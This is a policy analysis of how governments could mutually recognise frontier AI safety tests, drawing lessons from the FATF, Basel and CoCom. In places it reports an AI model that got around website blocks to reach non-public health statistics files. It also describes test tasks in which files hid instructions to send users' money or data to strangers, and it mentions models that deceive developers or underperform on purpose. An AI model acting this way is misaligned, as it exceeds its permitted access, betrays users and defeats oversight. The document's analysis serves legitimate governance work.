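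Incident reports are harder to combine because the rules define incidents differently. Under the code, if thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the developer has five days to tell the AI Office. It may not have to tell California, because SB 53 counts such a theft only if it leads to death or injury. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that a June draft of a federal law dropped the state laws' requirement of actual harm, but left out models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, which the state laws include. A company subject to all these definitions would do best to report every incident to every regulator.

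An incident in Australia probably fell outside SB 53's definition because the files involved held aggregated data and nobody was hurt. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around website blocks and reached non-public files in a Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI told the government months later. Australia's review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of such incidents, and the government accepted all of the review's 18 recommendations, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

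A developer that submits the same file to California and the AI Office saves on testing, but each regulator has to read the file and reach its own view. This is not mutual recognition, because California receives the documents but does not approve the model, so it makes no decision that the AI Office could recognise. Reusing the file is probably the most that present laws allow, and it needs no agreement between governments.

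### What the joint tests found

To go further, regulators need to know whether another country's test would have produced the same result as their own. The network of safety institutes has run three joint exercises relevant to this question.

American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint testing exercise in November 2024. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes it as a proof of concept. The institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on whether it made up facts about a text it was given, and on its abilities in several languages.

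The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether safeguards worked equally well across languages. Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages with more than 6,000 translated prompts. An AI model scored the answers and people checked the scores. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) says the institutes mainly wanted to develop a common method and treated the scores as secondary.

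The third exercise, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Nine institutes took part, including those of Japan, Canada and Kenya. The part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information used 158 tasks, half on each risk, in English and eight other languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport, while in others the request was innocent but a file contained hidden instructions to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The tools were simulated.

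Two unnamed models acted as agents, and two others judged them alongside human annotators. In English, the agents behaved safely in only about 40% of tasks, slightly more often than in other languages overall. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the best result in any language was about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other. The highest scores in the earlier test of conversations were around 99%, although that test used different models and topics.

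The exercise was less informative about differences between national teams, because Singapore ran the main tests for everyone. France and South Korea tried variations of their own. The clearest differences came from how testers scored the answers and set up the test:

- **Scoring.** One AI judge disagreed with the human annotators on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%. For most languages the judges were more lenient. If every disagreement were in the lenient direction, a model that people passed 40% of the time would get 63% from the first judge.
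- **Settings.** Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two cybersecurity benchmarks on two other models. One model became less accurate as they raised its "temperature", which controls how random its output is. The other hardly changed. Doubling the limit on how much text the agents could process produced almost no extra successes.
- **Faults in the test.** The models ran into bugs in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. If a model failed half of all tasks, bugs affected 6.5% to 20% of the whole test. The tasks were still solvable another way, but the scores may have been too low.

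The finding about text limits may not hold for current models. UK AISI warns that a low limit could hide the abilities of more capable models, which might make better use of a higher limit.

### When to trust a foreign test

A bare score from another country isn't enough, because chance alone can produce a sizeable gap between two institutes' results. If each institute tests a model on a different set of 158 equally difficult tasks, and the model's true pass rate is 40%, their results will be within about 11 percentage points of each other 95% of the time. A regulator that sets a limit should therefore leave a margin and not accept a foreign result that is only just on the safe side.

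Testers should also say exactly what they did. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the essential details: the system, the tools and software around it, the methods for drawing out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. Records of each step an agent took are just as important, since an agent can plan something harmful and then fail by accident.

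Spot checks take much less work than a second full test. If a fifth of a foreign institute's results were wrong, rerunning 20 tasks chosen at random would find at least one error 99% of the time. The chance would fall to 64% if only one in twenty were wrong. Models don't always behave the same way twice, so the checker would have to repeat each task several times before calling a mismatch an error.

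Not every partner can make such checks. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a 2026 study of evaluation in Africa, reports that in the second exercise Kenya annotated the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but Singapore chose the models, built the tools and led the work. The study found no record that Kenya could repeat the evaluation or had direct access to the models. Kenya had more influence in the third exercise, for which it wrote ten new fraud tasks. Still, a country that can't rerun a test has to take the result on trust. A recognition agreement should give every member the right to repeat a sample of the tests, and pay for the computing time of members that can't afford it.

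### Crosswalks, questionnaires and specifications

A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. NIST and Singapore published one in 2023 between NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. Other crosswalks link each of these frameworks to ISO/IEC 42001. A company that has documented its testing for Singapore can look up which NIST outcomes those documents support and write only what is missing.

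Crosswalks match topics better than they match strictness. Two frameworks may both require a robustness test, though one accepts a written paragraph and the other requires measurements. Chains of crosswalks also lose information. Suppose three frameworks have 50 requirements each, and 40 of the requirements in each framework match 40 in the next. A company that follows the first framework can be sure of meeting only 30 of the third's requirements, because the gaps may fall in different places. Regulators can use a crosswalk to find where a foreign file covers a subject, but they need to read that part before accepting it.

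The G7's Hiroshima AI Process has a common questionnaire, which the OECD has run since February 2025. About 20 organisations published answers in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The questionnaire covers risk assessment, security, transparency, governance, labelling of AI content, safety research and wider social benefits. Taking part is voluntary and nobody verifies the answers, so it only gives safety files a common list of topics. The G7 updated the framework in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts in Évian the next month did not mention the process.

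The Appia Foundation is working on the missing part, how an assessor should check a claim. OpenAI helped found it, and the Linux Foundation hosts it. Appia plans open, modular specifications that turn international standards into practical criteria for assessing models, infrastructure and applications. A hospital's supplier could then reuse an assessment of the model underneath its product and test only what it had added. The specifications would be especially useful to the auditors whom the six American companies are hiring, though those auditors will have to start before anyone has much experience using them. Governments would also need to accredit assessors, since a founding company has an interest in how strict the criteria are.

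### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023) proposed a more ambitious arrangement in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They called it jurisdictional certification, and it would work in four steps:

1. States create an International AI Organization, which sets minimum standards for regulating civilian AI.
2. Each state writes those standards into its own law and enforces them on its own developers.
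3. The organisation examines the state's regulation and certifies the state if it is good enough. It does not license individual companies or models.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to sell those states AI inputs such as advanced chips.

Aviation works somewhat similarly. A UN agency audits national aviation regulators, and the United States restricts flights by airlines from countries whose regulators fall short. The proposal keeps foreign inspectors out of private laboratories, which makes it easier for governments to accept. It would also simplify recognition, because a regulator could rely on one judgment about a country's whole system, much as the FDA relies on European inspectorates it has assessed.

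The trade ban is the weakest part. Nearly any exporter may have used AI to design a product or answer its customers, and customs officers can't detect this by inspecting the goods. Users can also download open-weight models without going through customs. A ban would invite disputes under trade law because it would treat identical goods differently based on how companies made them. Restricting it to AI services and chips would make it easier to enforce but would put less pressure on states that buy few chips.

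The politics are even harder. Two countries account for nearly all frontier training, so the organisation could start with very few certificates, but those two are also the countries that others would find hardest to stop trading with. If the organisation refused to certify the United States, its members would have to choose between their own rules and access to most of the world's AI chips. Poorer countries, by contrast, could lose export markets because they lacked the staff to regulate an industry they barely have, unless the organisation exempted them or paid to train their regulators.

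Parts of Trager and colleagues' 2023 proposal have since reappeared. According to Lehane, after the G7 summit in June 2026 Sam Altman proposed an American-led forum that would make AI available to countries and companies that follow its rules. Like the 2023 proposal, this ties access to compliance, but it offers the technology as a reward and puts one country in the lead. The international institution suggested in the September call is closer to the 2023 proposal but has no trade ban. Neither newer plan yet has a method for deciding whether a country's regulation is good enough, which is the part of the 2023 proposal that would be most useful for mutual recognition.

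### Tests that governments won't share

Some of the most important tests are secret. The June order assigns the National Security Agency to run classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). There are good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may teach someone how to make one, and developers can train a model to pass questions they have seen. But if a government withholds the questions, the method and the score, other governments have no result to recognise.

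Lehane argues that American states should leave such reviews to federal experts, partly because they have access to classified systems. Most foreign governments, like the states, lack that access. Close intelligence partners such as Britain and Australia may see some results, but Kenya and Brazil almost certainly will not. A classified test could therefore work within a small alliance but would be a poor basis for a standard that many countries follow.

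Governments can publish the method, the number of tasks, the scoring rules and the margin of error without releasing the test questions. Before testing, they can also publish a digital fingerprint of the question set, which reveals none of the questions but lets a trusted checker confirm later that nobody changed them. Several institutes could each write part of the test and keep it secret, so that none had to rely entirely on another's questions and a single leak could not give a developer all of them.

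The AI Act already allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators under an arrangement that protects it adequately. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. A confidentiality arrangement between the AI Office and a future Australian regulator could let both read the same unredacted model report. Such an arrangement would be much quicker to negotiate than full mutual recognition, and each regulator would learn how the other assesses reports before relying on its judgment.

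## How members are monitored and what a breach costs

A country that relies on its partners' tests needs some assurance that they will keep following the standard. They have a reason to do so if breaking it costs more, on average, than it brings in. Let *p* be the chance that the other members detect a breach and act on it, *L* the value of the access they would withdraw, and *G* the gain from the breach. A member stays compliant if

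*p* × *L* > *G*.

The buyer state in the earlier example about joining would save $3 billion by secretly ignoring the standard. If the members caught it and cut it off, it would lose $12 billion, the difference between its $20 billion of access and its $8 billion outside option. A leading producer might gain far more, say $30 billion, by releasing a powerful model months before it passes the required tests.

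| | Gain from the breach (*G*) | Access lost (*L*) | Chance of punishment needed (*G* ÷ *L*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small buyer state | 3 | 12 | More than 25% |
| Leading producer | 30 | 12 | More than 250%, which is impossible |

The same penalty deters the buyer state, but it would not deter the producer even if detection were certain. In practice the producer would probably lose less than 12, because it makes much of what the other members could withhold. They would also be slower to punish it. If members have a 50% chance of detecting a breach and a 60% chance of then acting, *p* is 30%, which is just enough to deter the buyer state. Against a producer whose chips they all need, the chance of acting might be close to zero.

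Long breaches are easier to deter than short ones because inspectors have more time to notice them. If inspectors have a 10% chance of noticing a breach each quarter, they have a 34% chance of noticing one that lasts a year. A single training run may finish within one quarter, which would leave them only a 10% chance of noticing it while it is under way.

### What inspectors can check now

| Subject | Method and who uses it | Maturity in late 2026 | What it misses |
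|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and locations | Export records, licence reports and site visits, mainly by BIS | In use, but run by individual governments | Smuggled chips, and what buyers compute |
| Large data centres | Satellite images, permits and company statements, used by researchers such as Epoch AI | Good for the largest sites | Smaller sites, and what any site is computing |
| Training runs | Developers' own reports to regulators | Reporting in use; technical checks still mostly research | Runs that nobody reports |
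| Model tests | Safety institutes, auditors and the developers themselves | In use, mostly voluntary | Models nobody submits, and models that underperform on purpose |
| Incident reports | Developers report to regulators | Compulsory in some places, with differing definitions | Incidents that developers overlook or report late |

Training runs are the hardest of these to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking AI chips instead of searching for data centres, because hidden data centres would be difficult to find. For example, about 30,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months. They would draw roughly 40 megawatts, and most sites that small do not appear on Epoch AI's public list. A chip register would be more likely to reveal such a cluster, since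 nearly all advanced chips come from a few factories.

A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would also check how owners use their chips. A technical body could limit how much data chips exchange and how quickly. These limits would help to separate training from running a finished model, because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while running one usually requires much less exchange. Inspectors could also monitor a data centre from outside by measuring its power use, heat and network traffic, though these measurements give only indirect evidence of how the chips are used.

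The treaty aims to stop large-scale training, which is much stricter than the reporting and testing rules that governments are considering. Its methods could also support milder rules, such as a duty to declare large runs. But the methods are not ready, and the draft tasks the technical body with developing better ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that hold up against highly capable AI.

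For now, a coalition has a reasonable chance of noticing that a customer's chips have gone missing or that a developer has released a model without testing it, but a much lower chance of noticing a secret training run.

### What a place on the FATF's list costs

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) publishes two lists of countries with weak controls against money laundering. Countries on the grey list have agreed to fix these weaknesses under closer monitoring. For countries on the blacklist, the FATF asks other governments to require extra checks and take countermeasures. In February 2021, nineteen countries were on the grey list and only Iran and North Korea were on the blacklist (Kida and Paetzold 2021, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*).

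Foreign banks may leave a grey-listed country to reduce their compliance costs, even though grey-listing doesn't prohibit any transactions. Kida and Paetzold studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017 and found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) found a smaller drop of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country with a quarterly GDP of $25 billion, the drop would be $1.9 billion by the older estimate and $325 million to $650 million by the newer one.

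Some earlier studies found little or no effect. One that used payment records found listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments but sent about as many as before. The newer study's results probably differ partly because it tries to separate the effect of the listing itself from changes banks make while the FATF is still evaluating a country.

After a country leaves the list, inflows recover only 40% to 70% of the loss, according to Lagarda and Verastegui. This makes the threat of listing more frightening but gives a country already on the list less reason to reform. The drop was also concentrated in developing countries and economies that trade a lot, so listing, like the chip penalty, mostly affects countries that depend on outsiders. The studies measured capital flows and payments, so they don't show that listing reduces money laundering.

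An AI coalition could publish a similar list of countries that fail to enforce its standard. Banks act on the FATF's lists partly because their own regulators may punish them for careless dealings with listed countries. Chip sellers and cloud providers would need a comparable reason to avoid countries with weak AI testing, and they don't currently have one.

### Bank rules that the largest members postpone

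The Basel Committee's decisions on bank capital have no legal force (Basel Committee, *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III*, 2026), so each member has to write them into its own rules. Other members then review those rules and publish a grade. In December 2014, the Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* gave the EU's rules the second-worst of four grades, "materially non-compliant". Its *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States* gave American rules the second-best.

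The reviews seem to do some good. Reviewers found 98 flaws in national rules, and regulators later dealt with most of them, according to *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment*. Members have a worse record on deadlines. They were supposed to apply the last parts of Basel III from January 2023. By the end of September 2025, around 80% of member jurisdictions had the new credit-risk rules in effect, but only about 40% had the market-risk rules in effect, the Basel Committee reports. Only about a third had all of these parts in effect, according to *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*.

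One large member's delay can spread to others, as it did with the market-risk rules. These set how much capital a bank needs against losses on the shares, bonds and derivatives it trades. The Committee adopted them in January 2016 and finished revising them in 2019. The EU planned to apply them from January 2025 but postponed them twice, mainly because the United States had not made clear when or how it would apply them. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) softened them until the end of 2029. Among other things, it lets banks cancel out any increase in required capital that the new rules would cause.

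EU governments and the European Parliament had six months to veto the delay, according to Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years awaiting US standards*. The Commission also plans permanent changes to match American rules (Wilkes, 2026, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*).

The American proposal of March 2026 also departs from the agreement. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), Governor Michael Barr counted more than 20 departures that would materially weaken the standard and feared "a race to the bottom". Staff said the proposal as a whole would still be stricter than Basel. Vice Chair Michelle Bowman pointed out that the largest departure, which stops banks from using their own models for credit risk, raises their capital requirements.

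Nobody penalised the United States for being late. Instead, the EU relaxed its own rules so that its banks would not be at a disadvantage. Governments could easily do the same if the United States delayed an AI testing standard that they had all promised to enforce at home.

### CoCom and the Toshiba case

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, an informal committee founded in 1949. CoCom decided by consensus and left enforcement to each government. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* reports that the allies tended to apply looser limits than the United States and gave trade a higher priority, and cites a 1987 estimate that the system cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year. In 1981, according to the National Academies, President Reagan persuaded the allies to call CoCom's first ministerial meeting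 in 25 years.

Firms were breaking the rules throughout this period. In 1987, the public learned that Japan's Toshiba Machine had sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. Norway's Kongsberg had supplied the electronic controls. Investigators then found that Kongsberg had worked since the early 1970s with toolmakers in France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom to sell the Soviets potentially dangerous equipment. Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, concludes that few NATO members seemed to be enforcing their export laws adequately.

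According to the National Academies, Japan responded by prosecuting two executives and amending its export law to let its trade ministry restrict exports for reasons of international security for the first time. These were serious consequences, but the Soviet navy already had the machines. The chance of detection had been low for more than a decade, so a heavier legal penalty would not have deterred these companies much.

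Today's controls on chipmaking machines also depend on each government to watch its own exporters. These governments could catch more breaches by sharing licence records and inspecting one another's largest exports.

### Penalties strict enough to work and mild enough to accept

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argued in a July 2026 Brookings commentary that an AI standard needs enforcement comparable to the FATF's and Basel's. He wanted the G7 to accept the AI companies' offer of common standards, but with civil society involvement and government oversight. His standards would also cover how the companies treat competitors, including application developers' access to computing power and audits of the companies' conduct.

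Wheeler is right that rules like these need enforcement, since a company that opens its infrastructure to rivals may lose customers to them. But of his two precedents, the FATF and Basel, only the FATF's lists measurably harm the countries they name. Basel's largest members have postponed or rewritten rules they agreed to years ago.

The main objection to strict penalties is that they may keep out the producers a coalition most needs. A producer that would gain $2 billion by joining might fear a 20% chance that the members will penalise it by mistake. If the penalty is $12 billion, its expected loss is $2.4 billion, which is more than it would gain, so it stays out. Bowman made a similar point about Basel, saying that if the Committee demanded "blind adherence", she would question whether the United States should take part.

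Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, warned that a company could become "unassailable" in other countries by owning and enforcing standards, according to Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). The G7 leaders who heard the companies' offer made no binding commitments, as The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports. They agreed to impartial evaluations and common methods of assessment, according to the G7 Research Group.

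Better monitoring would let a coalition use milder penalties. A penalty of $4 billion with a 75% chance of detection costs a cheat $3 billion on average, the same as a $12 billion penalty with a 25% chance. But if the extra monitoring doesn't produce more false accusations, the cautious producer's expected loss from a mistake falls from $2.4 billion to $0.8 billion, so it joins. The coalition could also increase its penalties in steps, as the FATF does with its two lists. It might publish the breach first, then require extra tests, and withhold chips only if the member still refused to comply.

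### Who could discipline the United States or a leading company?

The United States depends on Dutch lithography, Taiwanese manufacturing and Korean memory, so its partners could hurt it badly by cutting off supplies, but they would also hurt themselves. If a cutoff cost the United States $50 billion and its partners $40 billion, the partners would not impose one over a breach that had cost them $5 billion, and Washington would know this.

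A smaller penalty is more credible. The partners could stop recognising American test reports, which might cost American developers $4 billion in repeated tests and delays, and cost the partners themselves $1 billion. That penalty would deter minor breaches, such as withholding incident reports, but not one worth $30 billion. China's rare-earth restrictions suggest that dependence on a foreign supplier can restrain even the United States. But China was protecting its own companies, and the Netherlands seems very unlikely to take a similar risk for a testing standard.

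Two rivals can also keep each other to an agreement by threatening to abandon their own restraint if the other breaks it. Suppose the earlier game over a dangerous capability may continue for further rounds, and a single breach ends cooperation for good. Each state earns 3 per round while both hold back. A state that breaks the agreement earns 4 once and 1 in every later round. Holding back earns more on average if the chance of another round is always above one in three. If the other side takes an extra round to notice the breach, the state that cheats earns 4 twice, and the chance has to be above 58%.

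If the United States and China could detect breaches quickly, they could restrain each other through the threat of retaliation, without an outside enforcer. The threat fails if one breach gives a state a lasting lead, because the other may never be able to catch up and retaliate. This risk is greatest for the most powerful AI systems, where a limit would matter most.

A leading company is easier to discipline than a superpower, though fines alone may not be enough. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would risk a $600 million fine in Europe, which may be less than it could earn by releasing a model early. A one-year ban from the European market would cost it much more, $5 billion in sales if Europe provided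 a quarter of its revenue. European businesses would also lose access to the model, so the threat of a ban is more believable when they can switch to a rival's.
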